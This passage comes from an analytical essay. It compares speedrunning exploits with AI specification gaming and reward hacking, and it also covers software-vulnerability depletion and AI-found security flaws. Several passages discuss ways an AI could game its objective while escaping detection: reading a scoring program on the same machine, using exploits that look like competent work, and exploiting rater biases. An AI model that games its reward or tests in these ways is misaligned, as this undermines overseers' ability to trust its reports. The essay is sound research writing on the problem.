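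Kotaku's *Super Mario Bros. Speedrunner Claims He’s Being Sabotaged* (2026) covers a more recent dispute over "input swapping", or changing between a keyboard and a controller during a run to make some sections easier. In October 2025 the game's moderation team voted eight to one to allow it under certain conditions. Niftski then used it to match theoretically perfect play on individual levels, and moderators cited his progress as a reason to reconsider. In February 2026 they voted 14 to two to ban it. Niftski accused the record holder, averge11, of rigging the vote to stop him. averge11 replied that there was no excuse for some of the behaviour he had documented.

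The contest continued anyway, and in June a third runner, LeKukie, beat averge11's record by three frames, according to Guinness World Records. In *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy*, Velasco (2026) reports that one of the game's best runners came within two frames of a perfect run during a Halloween livestream. It isn't clear whether the ban still applied by then.

Communities have also had to decide what to do with code execution. Smith (2026) mentions in *Super Mario Bros just got its “holy grail” glitch* that some communities have split their categories into runs with and without it. TASVideos accepts it among its standard runs only for any%, and requires those runs to use it to the fullest extent.

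Another TASVideos rule deals with the clearest proxy in speedrunning, the completion percentage that some games display. In 100% runs of these games, communities usually use the percentage to decide whether a player has done everything. But a player who can corrupt memory may be able to raise it without completing anything. TASVideos therefore forbids runners from manipulating completion statistics directly and counts only real events in the game.

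### Does it matter that the runner is satisfied?

A defender of the argument can say it doesn't matter that the proxy and the goal don't diverge for the runner, because they don't diverge for an AI agent that maximises its reward either. DeepMind (2020) distinguishes two views of "specification gaming", which means satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving what its author intended. Researchers judging a learning algorithm can see it as a valid way to get a high reward, while for the people who designed the reward it is a problem. On this view, the runner stands for an optimizer that is indifferent to the designers' intent, which is the case people worry about.

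This reply is good but limited. The boat agent did well by its own score, and only the people who wanted a race lost out. Speedrunners likewise show that a capable searcher with a score, and no reason to respect anyone's intentions, will use whatever the system permits. But they don't show whether performance on the goal keeps getting worse as the search gets stronger. Answering that requires formal results about proxies and experiments that measure both the proxy and the goal.

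Runners aren't really indifferent to the designers' intent, either. Many games contain cheat codes, such as the one in *Sonic the Hedgehog* that lets players choose which level to start from, and these codes are often the fastest way to finish the game. An optimizer indifferent to intent would use them. Runners ban them because, according to Hemmingsen, the designers included them on purpose, so using them subverts nothing. He says that ignoring the designers' intentions and subverting them amount to much the same thing, but with cheat codes they lead to opposite choices.

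Similarly, a tool-assisted run of a modified *Super Mario Bros.* on TASVideos used a level-selection system to skip 87.5% of the game. Nobody would ordinarily count that as a speedrun, but the rules didn't exclude it. The TASVideos judge wrote that the submission had exposed a weakness "of omission", which the site then corrected. An agent told to finish as fast as possible might well try the level select first. So speedrunning probably makes exploits look cleverer than they need to be, because runners have already ruled out many of the dull ones.

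The bigger difference is that a speedrunning exploit is easy to notice and repair. When somebody finishes *Vice City* in 12 minutes and the previous record was 53, the drop is obvious. The runner has posted a video and usually explains the trick. Nobody has lost money or been hurt, and the moderators can open a new leaderboard with little effort and let the old times stand.

Rewriting a rule does take work. *Metroid Dread Leaderboard Governance Omnibus (2023-1)* (2023) announces a ban on using a controller's turbo function, which presses a button repeatedly and automatically, for one way of firing missiles. The moderators had spent months weighing tighter limits on turbo against splitting the leaderboards. They still had to leave accidental uses to the judgement of whoever checked the run. These are small burdens for a hobby, but they suggest that rewriting a rule could be slow and contentious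 where people's jobs or money depended on it.

An exploit is harder to notice when it looks like good play. The forum post *Moving runs on Switch to separate category* explains that some emulators let a player reverse direction with frame-perfect timing because they handle opposite buttons differently from others. Banning those emulators wouldn't solve the problem, because a small background program can do the same thing. Moderators couldn't detect it unless they made runners show which programs were open.

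The *Super Mario Bros.* moderators have taken precautions of this sort. Their *Category Rearrangement* notice requires anyone who submits an any% time below 4:57 on the American version to include the whole session, and anyone using an emulator to show their inputs throughout. They can require this because runners want their times on the leaderboard. The warps were easier to catch because they cut records by half or more and their discoverers wanted credit. An AI system that raised its score by 2% with a method that looked like competent work would be much harder to catch, and its overseers might not know that a rule needed rewriting.

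## What follows from old games never being patched?

Nintendo can't recall the cartridges it sold in the 1980s and 1990s, so any mistake in them is permanent. A trick that players find in one of these games still works decades later, and others can build on it. The credits warp in *Ocarina of Time* relies on a flaw that players first used to change the contents of treasure chests. If Nintendo had been able to fix the flaw then, the record time would probably not have dropped so sharply in 2020.

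Patching does the most damage to exploits that need many steps, so a game that never changes is an unusually good place to find them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exploit depends on four earlier tricks and the developer has a 30% chance of fixing each one before anyone finds the last piece. If the fixes are independent, all four tricks survive with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%. With eight tricks, the probability is about 6%. In a game that never changes, it is 100% for any number of tricks. A fix doesn't always end the chain, because a searcher can sometimes replace a lost trick with another.

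Runners also lose nothing by publishing their exploits. On a maintained system, publishing a flaw can prompt a fix, so people who want to keep using it have a reason to stay quiet. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), calls the period when only the discoverer and a few associates use a flaw "private exploitation". He had no good data on how long it lasts, though some observers put it at about a month. The developer can't respond to the exploit during this period, so the flaw stays unpatched for a while even on a maintained system.

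### Games that still change

Many newer games receive updates, and players don't always welcome them. Backus interviewed six players, all graduate students in one department, so their views may not be typical. One complained that the developers of a Spider-Man game had made it "kind of boring" by removing bugs. Others wanted serious bugs fixed, particularly in competitive games, where one player's exploit spoils the game for someone else.

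A patch to a game that people play alone on their own machines affects only those who install it. A runner who keeps an old copy can keep using its flaws if the category allows that version. Runners already choose between releases when one is easier to break, as they did with the Wii version of *Ocarina of Time* and the disk version of *Super Mario Bros.* When a searcher can choose the version, fixing a flaw in one release does not protect the game if another release still has it.

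A developer who runs the only copy of a program on its own servers can stop people from using an unpatched version. Most other software falls somewhere between this and a game cartridge, since the developer can release a fix but can't ensure that everyone installs it. Rescorla notes that many machines remain vulnerable months after a fix comes out because their owners haven't installed it.

### Do the flaws run out?

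If developers keep removing flaws and add none, new ones should become harder to find. Security researchers have tested this on maintained software, which makes it a useful comparison for speedrunning. Rescorla began with a standard model from software reliability, in which people discover flaws at the rate

rate(t) = N b e^(−bt)

where *N* is the number of flaws in the program at release, *b* is how quickly people find them and *t* is the time since release. The rate is proportional to the number of flaws left, so it falls as the supply runs down. If the rate stays flat instead, the supply is effectively endless as far as anyone can tell from the data.

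He took his data from a public US database of security flaws, as it stood in May 2003, and kept the programs that had at least 20 recorded flaws and a release date he could find. He then looked closely at four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 flaws each. None showed a statistically significant fall in the number of flaws found per quarter. He also grouped 1,391 flaws by the year they first appeared in released software. Of the four groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

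Rescorla failed to find depletion, which is weaker than showing that it doesn't happen. Seven of his eight fitted slopes pointed downwards, but the two datasets overlap and most of the slopes could easily be due to chance. He tried to choose assumptions that favoured finding an improvement, so the lack of a clear one is still surprising.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. Depletion should be easier to see there. They collected 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years and searched the project's change records by hand to find when each had entered the code. Of these, 87 (62%) were "foundational", meaning they were already in the first version studied, from May 1998. At least 61% of the lines in the last version they studied had also not changed since then. This old code is the closest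 thing in maintained software to an old game cartridge, except that the developers kept removing flaws from it.

Reports of foundational flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Only one of seven models fitted well. Under that model, the expected rate fell from about one report every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and people had found an estimated 67.6% of the foundational flaws, which would leave roughly 40. Half of the foundational flaws they found took at least 2.6 years to come to light. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had estimated that the flaws began to run out sooner and did so faster, but Ozment later added a note telling readers to use the slower figures.

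Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking. Vulnerability reports would also fall if security researchers lost interest in old code, just as a speedrun record stands for years when nobody plays the game. Without that measurement, it is hard to compare their result with *Software Security Economics*, which looked for diminishing returns in Mozilla's software and two Apache web server projects and found no evidence that the rate of fixes was falling.

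A longer study supports the OpenBSD result, with a qualification. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covers 263 flaws in OpenBSD over 22 years and 1,630 in the web browser Firefox over nine. The number of flaws per line of code fell in both programs. Some of that decline comes from the method, because the study counted only flaws that had been found, and people have had less time to find those in recent versions. The density of flaws in newly added code rose and fell without any clear improvement. Developers who keep changing a program therefore keep giving searchers new code to examine, whereas the code on a game cartridge stays the same.

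### What the next flaw costs

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured effort directly. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. To estimate what more machines would have achieved, they compressed the timings of these runs and assumed that the machines would instantly share all the information they gathered.

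They found that each additional flaw requires an exponential increase in the number of machines. Their explanation starts from the number of different flaws that a simple fuzzer can expect to find in *n* tries:

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Here *pᵢ* is the chance that a single try reveals flaw *i*. Suppose one flaw turns up once in 1,000 tries, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000, and so on. A searcher will probably find the first within 1,000 tries, but will need about 2,000 in total to find the second and 4,000 to find the third. Each new flaw then takes about as many additional tries as all the earlier searching combined.

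Finding a known flaw again is much easier, because twice as many machines find it in about half the time. (Böhme and Falk's way of simulating extra machines guarantees this second result, but not the first.) A defender who searches first therefore has an advantage. In their hypothetical example, Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month, finds five more and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need about 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

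That advantage depends on the attacker using the same fuzzer. When Böhme and Falk asked other security researchers about the results, one replied that better ways of generating inputs can reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude. Progress may also change suddenly without a better tool. In libxml2, a widely used library for reading structured documents, one of the fuzzers unexpectedly began reaching new code faster. When Böhme and Falk let it run for three months, its progress had two distinct phases, a little like the trend breaks in some speedrunning records.

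The effect of stronger optimization depends on where the added strength comes from. Extra attempts with the same method bring rapidly diminishing returns, while a better method can make previously unreachable flaws easy to find. The number of flaws found per year doesn't show whether a program has few flaws left or whether the remaining ones are too hard to find with current tools.

### Stronger searchers in 2026

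Firefox shows what can happen when the searcher improves. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early scan of the browser with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, led to fixes for 22 security flaws. Mozilla then used an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 flaws in a single release. That is about a sixth as many as Shi and colleagues collected for nine years of Firefox. The comparison is rough, since people count flaws differently and the two scans may have differed in scale, but it suggests that Firefox was not close to running out of flaws.

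According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high in severity and only 11 low, and the ones it disclosed included some that were 15 and 20 years old. eWeek's *Claude Mythos Discovers 271 Security Bugs in Firefox* adds that the model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. That bug must date from about 1999, near the start of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and it went unfound through more than two decades of work by developers known for their attention to security.

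These results are stronger evidence of finding more flaws than of finding deeper ones. Mozilla said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, as quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. But no human team could have found so many so quickly. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, drew the optimistic conclusion that the defects are finite and defenders can "finally find them all".

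AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* disputes the second half of that. AISLE, a security company with a commercial interest in the question, agrees that the number of flaws is finite but argues that software is nowhere near running out of them. It says each better tool reveals flaws that nobody could find before, with more behind them that nobody can find yet. The jump from 22 to 271 fits this account, but it would also fit Holley's if the next, stronger model found very little. Repeated scans of the same code by successive models would show who is right, if someone recorded the cost of each scan.

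Cryptography is a different kind of reviewed target because the flaw can be in the mathematics instead of the program. HAWK is a method for producing digital signatures, which prove that a message comes from its sender, and was meant to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes the discovery of a weakness in HAWK, which researchers at the university helped design.

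According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher working with it was not an expert in the relevant mathematics and mostly gave advice on managing the project. The attack halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the original security, but HAWK would then lose much of what made it attractive.

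Two years of review had therefore left a serious weakness in place. Another target in the same work, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), held up much better. AES protects much of everyday internet traffic, and experts have studied it for more than two decades. Mythos Preview made the best attack of its type 200 to 800 times faster, but only against a weakened version that uses seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling. The full cipher is still secure. We would expect this if long scrutiny leaves fewer weaknesses to find, or if it selects designs that had few to begin with, but two ciphers are too few to tell which.

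The AES result also took some human persistence. Claude at first declined the problem because it thought improvement was impossible, and early runs ended with messages that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. An Anthropic researcher told it several times to keep looking for something new. Its first judgement was reasonable but wrong, much like that of the players who had ruled out code execution in *Super Mario Bros.*

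Mythos Preview also found practical attacks on two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent, but Anthropic reports that they work only against versions with 13 of LEA's 24 rounds and 6 of Serpent's 32. The weakness in HAWK was more serious, but HAWK was still a candidate, so no software in use had to change. A strong searcher helps the defender most at this stage, before a design is in use. Speedrunners, by contrast, could start searching a cartridge game for exploits only once it was on sale, when Nintendo could no longer fix it.

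### Blocking the best exploit

If a developer blocks an exploit, the optimizer switches to the highest-scoring option that remains, which may be similar to the blocked one. Writers on AI safety call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. Speedrunning moderators face a small version of it, since a runner can replace a banned emulator with a background program that has the same effect.

How much blocking an exploit achieves depends on how much better it is than the next best option. In the invented game from the previous section, jumping over a low wall saves 54 minutes and slipping through walls saves 18. Raising the low wall therefore adds 36 minutes to the run and restores six of the ten levels. But if a gap beside the wall saves 53 minutes, raising the wall adds only one minute and restores almost nothing. In a system with many similarly effective exploits, a developer can patch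 for years and see little change in behaviour.

Patching also favours exploits that are hard to see, because developers can only fix what they notice. After many rounds, the exploits that remain will tend to be the ones that look like good work. Experiments on AI systems are needed to show whether repairing a system's reward has this effect.

Patching can work without removing every exploit, as long as the intended route scores better than any exploit the optimizer can find, after allowing for the effort of finding it. Code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* takes longer than normal play, so it has no effect on ordinary records even though nobody has fixed it. Böhme and Falk's results suggest that a defender can make the next exploit considerably harder to find by searching first. However, a more capable optimizer needs less effort to find the same exploit, so a system that was safe with last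 year's model may need another search before it is used with this year's.

Security is less forgiving, because an intruder often needs only one way in. Rescorla's analysis shows how much then depends on the size of the supply. He compared publishing a flaw together with a fix against keeping quiet about it, and found that publishing reduces the expected cost of intrusions only if

p (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

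where *p* is the chance that attackers would otherwise find the same flaw, *C_priv* is the damage they would do while only they knew of it, and *C_pub* is the damage done after everyone hears of it, before all the machines are fixed. If *C_priv* is a quarter of *C_pub*, for example, then *p* must be above 80%. In a program with a vast supply of flaws, attackers are unlikely to find that particular one, and will probably get in through another.

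This is too pessimistic about searches on the scale of Mozilla's. Fixing 271 flaws at once may remove a large share of what a similar searcher would find, and the harm Rescorla attributes to publishing a flaw shrinks if users install the fix quickly. His formula also considers one flaw at a time, but a defender may be able to remove a whole class of them.

### Excluding flaws by proof

A mathematical proof could, in principle, remove a class of flaws completely. But no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem), and similar reasoning rules out a procedure that finds every flaw in every program. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discusses how people who verify programs have dealt with this limit and what it means for finding flaws in practice. People can still prove things about a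 particular program, especially one written with a proof in mind.

The choice of programming language can prevent some kinds of flaw. Shi and colleagues found that the developers of OpenBSD and Firefox made similar mistakes, especially in managing memory, and they attribute this to C and C++, which leave much of that work to the programmer. The credits warps in *Super Mario World* and *Ocarina of Time* depend on the same general kind of mistake. A language that blocked programs from using memory they had already freed would have prevented the *Ocarina* warp, even if nobody had foreseen it.

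But a proof covers only the claim it states. Anthropic had previously used Mythos Preview to find errors in programmers' implementations of cryptographic methods. A proof that a program implemented HAWK correctly would have ruled out such errors, but not the weakness in HAWK itself. Security proofs for the mathematics usually rest on an assumption too, such as that a certain problem is hard to solve.

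Deep exploits may be easier to exclude than shallow ones. "The program never writes outside its own memory" is precise enough to prove, but "the player plays the game as intended" is not, and runners who tried to define a glitchless run of *Ocarina of Time* ended up with a list instead of a general definition. A proof of memory safety would not have stopped the AI agent that outscored human players in *CoastRunners* without racing properly, because the agent didn't need a memory error. People impressed by code execution in old games may therefore be worrying about the kind of exploit that careful engineering handles best.

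### The "speedrun ruiner"

*Speedrun ruiner research idea*, a forum post, proposes a tool that would watch the memory of any game, recognise glitchy behaviour and prevent it, without anyone having to find each exploit first. Its author claims that if such a tool worked for games in general, it would probably also work for training AI systems by reward, as long as the systems weren't superintelligent. Both tasks involve distinguishing very skilled play from play that breaks the game.

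The post includes a scoring rule for such a tool. The tool gains 10 points for each glitch it blocks, multiplied by the glitch's importance, and loses 5 points for each clever but legitimate move it blocks, multiplied by the move's benefit in the game. It also loses points for slowing the game down and for needing many hours of glitch-free play as training data. The author, who had thought of the idea 20 minutes earlier, gave an 80% chance that it was worth doing, a 25% chance that anyone could build a general version and a 50% chance that the methods would transfer well to AI training. If the 50% figure assumes that somebody has built the tool, the chance that it gets built and its methods transfer well is about 12%.

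One commenter thought a general tool was close to impossible. The author replied that it could find where a game stores the player's position and watch for sudden changes, and do the same for the score and inventory. The author accepted that someone could easily design a game to defeat the tool, but thought the real question was whether a hostile player could defeat it in an ordinary game. I agree that this is the right question, but speedrunning gives some reason for pessimism. Runners would treat the tool as one more set of rules to get around, and a glitch that moved Mario gradually might escape a check for sudden changes in position.

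Another objection started from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers already train AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. If this method can teach a system a vague category like "glitch", developers can use it to train the AI to avoid glitches directly and don't need the tool. If it can't, the tool won't work either. The author conceded that this might be right but suggested that the tool could still be one cheap safeguard among several with different weaknesses. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on the weaknesses being different. A detector that monitors memory might meet that condition better than one trained on the same human judgements as the AI.

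A third commenter worried about what would happen if the tool succeeded. Some things people want may look like glitches, such as a virtual world that provides wonderful experiences using few resources, and a tool that always blocked such shortcuts could permanently rule them out. The author answered that the proposal was not meant for AI systems powerful enough for that to be a danger. In weaker systems, the same problem reduces performance, which the scoring rule tries to penalise.

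The tool would also miss many shallow exploits, since it looks for signs of trouble in memory. For example, a runner who lets Link die to avoid a walk leaves nothing unusual there.

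## What follows from games being deterministic, inspectable and free to retry?

Old console games respond the same way to the same inputs, can be inspected, and let players retry without penalty. People who make tool-assisted speedruns depend on these properties. In a game without any of them, even a flaw that was never fixed might go unused.

### How people build a tool-assisted run

TASVideos compares the input file of a TAS to the roll of paper in a player piano. Replaying the file works because the emulator is deterministic, so the same inputs from the same starting point always give the same result. "Frame advance" lets the maker of a run stop the game after every frame and take as long as necessary to choose the next input. Loading a save state undoes every mistake made since it was saved. Memory viewers show values stored in the game's memory, such as Mario's exact speed.

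In a beginner's exercise on TASVideos, the player looks for the first frame at which pressing a button gets past the title screen. The player saves a state well before that point and reloads it after each failed guess. A long run contains thousands of small searches like this. IgorOliveira66X spent three months on the code-execution run of *Super Mario World*. The run has 585,726 frames and took 74,172 re-records (returns to an earlier state), or about one for every eight frames.

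Viewing memory also removes much of the luck. A game usually computes its "random" numbers from values in memory, so a player who can see those values can often change a movement slightly and get a better result.

Exact replay lets other people check a run, because a file made on a secretly modified game will fail on the real one. It also ties the run to the conditions it was made in. IgorOliveira66X would have preferred a newer version of the emulator, but by then the run was too far along to convert its inputs.

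Noise would break exact replay, because the same inputs would no longer produce the same result. Runners also couldn't view memory if the system's internals were inaccessible, use save states if mistakes were permanent, or advance frame by frame if the system couldn't be paused. According to TASVideos, people probably can't make a TAS of most modern console games, because no emulator with the right tools exists, and mobile games are nearly always out of reach. The most spectacular runs therefore come from the systems that were easiest to search.

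Some games have only some of these properties. In *DSLE*, Gezgin, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) built software that lets AI agents fight the bosses of *Dark Souls: Remastered*, a difficult 2018 action game. They replayed identical inputs ten times from one saved game, and the fights had diverged by the twelfth input, about three seconds in, so a standard TAS would fail. The software can still read the game's memory, restart a fight automatically and run up to 30 copies on one machine.

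Those retries do no damage, but they take time because the game runs at its normal speed. A training run of 100,000 actions takes nearly seven hours, not counting restarts. Two standard methods for training agents by reward, PPO and DQN, produced no measurable learning in that many actions. A simple script that healed when its health was low, and otherwise alternated between walking forward and attacking, won 63 of 100 fights against the easiest boss but lost every fight against four harder ones.

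### The arithmetic of long exploits

Suppose an exploit needs 100 inputs, each of which succeeds 95% of the time. If the inputs are independent and one failure ruins the attempt, the whole sequence works with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A player who restarts after each failure needs about 3,400 inputs on average to complete the sequence, while a player who can save after every success needs about 105, because each failure wastes only one input.

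Small changes in reliability also matter a great deal. If each input succeeds 99.9% of the time, a sequence of 100 inputs succeeds about 90% of the time.

Inspecting a game's memory helps a player more with finding an exploit than with performing it. Suppose an exploit requires five choices with ten options each, and nothing visible happens until all five are right. The player may have to try 100,000 combinations. If a memory viewer shows whether each choice is right, the player can work them out one at a time, in at most 50 tries.

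An exploit can still work despite noise if it has few critical steps. If it needs three inputs and each succeeds 95% of the time, it works about 86% of the time. It can also work if the player can notice and correct errors. In the 100-input example, a player who corrects nine out of ten errors before they matter cuts the failure rate per input from 5% to 0.5%, so the whole sequence works about 61% of the time.

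Human runners give a rough idea of which exploits pass this test, because their timing is never perfect. Groß and colleagues explain that runners prefer to plan only the points they must pass through and leave the rest to skill, which gives them room to recover. Runners also work to make their tricks more reliable. Jay Bailey recommends two videos in a forum post that presents glitches as a picture of strong optimization. One shows a *Super Mario 64* run that no unassisted human could perform. The other shows runners using a property of the hardware to make a difficult glitch more consistent.

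An exploit's depth doesn't determine whether a person can perform it. SethBling reached the running code of *Super Mario World* by hand, while many tricks with simulated physics require timing that only a machine can manage. However, human play is a fairly mild test of an exploit, because the runner's inputs vary but the game still responds to any given input in exactly the same way, and the runner can practise the same few seconds for months.

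### Memorizing compared with reacting

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) measured how much an algorithm can gain from determinism alone. The Arcade Learning Environment is software that lets AI agents play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The console has no source of randomness, so an agent could get a high score by memorizing a good sequence of inputs and ignoring the screen.

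An algorithm called the Brute does essentially this. It records every sequence of actions it tries in a tree, along with the resulting observations and scores. In a deterministic game, one try is enough to learn exactly what a sequence scores. The Brute then repeats the best sequence so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one.

Machado and colleagues compared it with two agents that learn to react to what is on the screen. DQN uses a neural network, and Sarsa(λ) uses hand-designed visual features. Each agent played for 50 million frames, first in the normal games and then with "sticky actions", where the game has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of the new one. The table gives average scores over the last 100 games, without and then with sticky actions.

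| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute had the best score in two of the five games without noise, but with noise it came last in all five and lost between 62% and 100% of its score. Neither of the other agents lost more than about 19% in any game. In an earlier comparison with different rules, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games, so its scores in deterministic games had not shown this serious weakness.

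These results are old, and the learning agents were weak by current standards. The experiment also measured scores and did not look for exploits. Machado and colleagues mention a bug in another game, *Q\*bert*, that an agent can exploit with perfectly timed actions. They note that varying only the start of a game would not prevent this, because the game is still deterministic after that.

Later work confirms that fixed sequences work badly under noise. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested four algorithms in 155 environments with the same 25% chance of a repeated action. GORP, which learns a fixed sequence, solved 26, while DQN solved 76 and PPO solved 96. The fourth algorithm, SQIRL, solved 69. It explores at random much as GORP does, but it trains a neural network to estimate the value of actions in situations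 it hasn't seen before. GORP's low score therefore seems to come mostly from its inability to react, rather than from how it explores.

Noise is a much weaker obstacle if the searcher can first practise without it. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of traps and locked doors. The program saved each new kind of situation it reached, reloaded one and pressed random buttons from there. Reloading a situation instead of replaying the inputs that led to it cut the computation by at least a factor of ten.

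This search produced lists of inputs that were as brittle as the Brute's. Ecoffet and colleagues then used the lists to train neural networks in a noisy version of the game. Training succeeded in 40% of attempts with one list and in all five attempts with ten. The networks trained on ten lists finished the first level in 99.8% of noisy games.

The same team tried this on eleven difficult Atari games. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports that the networks' average scores under noise matched or beat those of the original lists in eight of them. The team also built a version without save states, which had to play its way back to promising situations. It averaged about 98,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 1.7 million for the version with save states. Its score was still rising when training stopped, so the comparison may exaggerate the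 value of save states. It still easily beat earlier methods, which suggests that save states greatly speed up this kind of search but aren't essential to it.

Noise can also interfere with the search itself. *Montezuma's Revenge* gives so few rewards that researchers give some agents an extra "curiosity" reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. According to *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), one such agent stopped making progress as soon as the game began repeating some of the agent's actions. A modified version explored most of the rooms under the same noise, so the problem was specific to the original method and researchers could fix it.

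### Does it matter that runners know the code?

In reply to Bailey's post, one reader objected that speedrunning glitches are amusing but "fundamentally based on out-of-game knowledge about the structure of the game". On this view, a runner who reads the game's memory is like a person who has seen the source code of the universe, and the comparison with AI would work only if the AI were in a simulation and somehow got out.

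Another commenter answered that evolutionary algorithms and learning agents are famous for finding glitches from inside a game, with no model of how it works. The commenter also mentioned chess endgame databases. Those are a poor example because they contain surprising moves but no bugs, and programs build them with complete knowledge of the rules, working backwards from finished positions.

The objection holds for many of the deepest exploits. IgorOliveira66X's run depends on knowing that a 387-byte routine in *Super Mario World* sits just before more than 500 bytes of unused memory. He removed the instruction that ends the routine, so the game carried on into code he had written there. Groß and colleagues give a similar example from *Ocarina of Time*, where a bottle trick relies on each item's internal number. A player is very unlikely to discover either exploit by watching the screen.

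Learning agents have found shallower bugs without this knowledge. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Ecoffet and colleagues' program found a sequence of actions that keeps the player in a treasure room where valuable gems go on appearing. Of the 57 runs that finished the first level, 51 got their highest score this way. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that another search program found a previously undocumented bug in the same game, and that the researchers had to write a detector to stop the program from exploiting it.

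The answer to the objection is right that a searcher can find some exploits without reading the code, but "from inside the game" overstates the case. The program that found the treasure-room bug could save and reload the game at will, which is an advantage from outside the game. Ecoffet and colleagues removed the runs that used the bug before they added noise, so their results don't show whether the exploit would still have worked with noise. *Expert-augmented actor-critic for ViZDoom and Montezumas Revenge* (2018) gives a little evidence about this. Its agents, which had learned partly from expert play, exploited a bug in only some of their games, though an agent scored 804,900 points in one of those games.

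None of these agents made a game run code that the agent had chosen. We would expect this from the earlier arithmetic, because code execution usually adds nothing to the score until many separate steps are in place. An agent that sees only the score can't tell when it is halfway there, whereas a person reading the game's memory can check each step.

AI systems also often have access to the outside knowledge that the objection assumes they lack. When an AI system takes a test, the test is the "game", and the outside knowledge might be a scoring program stored on the same computer, where the system could read it. Firefox's source code is public, so the AI models that found hundreds of flaws in it could inspect it much as a runner inspects a game with a memory viewer. IgorOliveira66X learned some of the techniques for the *Super Mario World* run with help from ChatGPT.

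### Where AI systems have the same advantages

Training environments are the closest match to an emulator. Ecoffet and colleagues expected most uses of reinforcement learning to require training in a simulator, because learning on a real robot is slow and can break it. Developers can save and restore a simulator's state and remove its randomness. In one of the Ecoffet team's tests, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, sometimes behind a latched door. PPO never earned a reward in a billion frames. The method with save states found solutions quickly, and after further training the arm succeeded in 99% of trials.

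But those trials took place in the same kind of simulator. A trick that exploits a mistake in the simulated physics will fail on a real arm, where the mistake doesn't exist. Ecoffet and colleagues also warn that in some noisy settings a lucky sequence may be impossible to repeat reliably, even for an agent that acts perfectly.

AI agents that write software have nearly all the advantages of a TAS maker. They can read the code, run the tests many times and restore earlier versions of their files. Retries seem valuable to such agents, since the number of tries per turn mattered more than the choice of model when Fujinuma and colleagues had AI agents speedrun games. But developers can limit some of these advantages by keeping the scoring code on another machine or restricting how often an agent learns its score.

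An AI system that transfers money or negotiates a contract has far fewer of them. It can't reload the conversation, and a failed attempt may cost money or alert someone. Suppose a successful exploit gains *G*, a failure costs *L* and the chance of success is *p*. A single attempt is worth making only if

p > L / (G + L)

When there is nothing to lose by failing, as in an emulator, any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile. If the loss from failure is twice the gain from success, the chance of success must be above two-thirds. The 100-input exploit that works 0.6% of the time is worth a single attempt only if the loss is less than about 0.6% of the gain.

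This protection weakens when the searcher can practise on a copy. Speedrunners work out a trick in an emulator, with every tool available, and then perform it live. An attacker can do the same with any program people can install at home, so only the final attempt has to be made on the real target. A company's staff or a financial market is harder to copy, and an exploit that works on a poor imitation may fail on the original.

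Noise also does little to stop exploits that have only one step. If people tend to give higher ratings to confident answers, a language model can benefit without precise timing. It can't rerun any one conversation, but if developers train it on users' ratings, it may in effect get millions of tries across different conversations.

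## What follows from games being bounded?

Games limit how much an exploit can gain, how much it can take over and how much damage it can do. No run can take less than zero seconds, and in practice times stop well above that. A player who can run any code on a console has no deeper exploit left to find. Anybody can stop the harm by switching the console off. An AI system that optimizes profit or watch time may face no such limits, or only very distant ones.

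### Two frames from perfect

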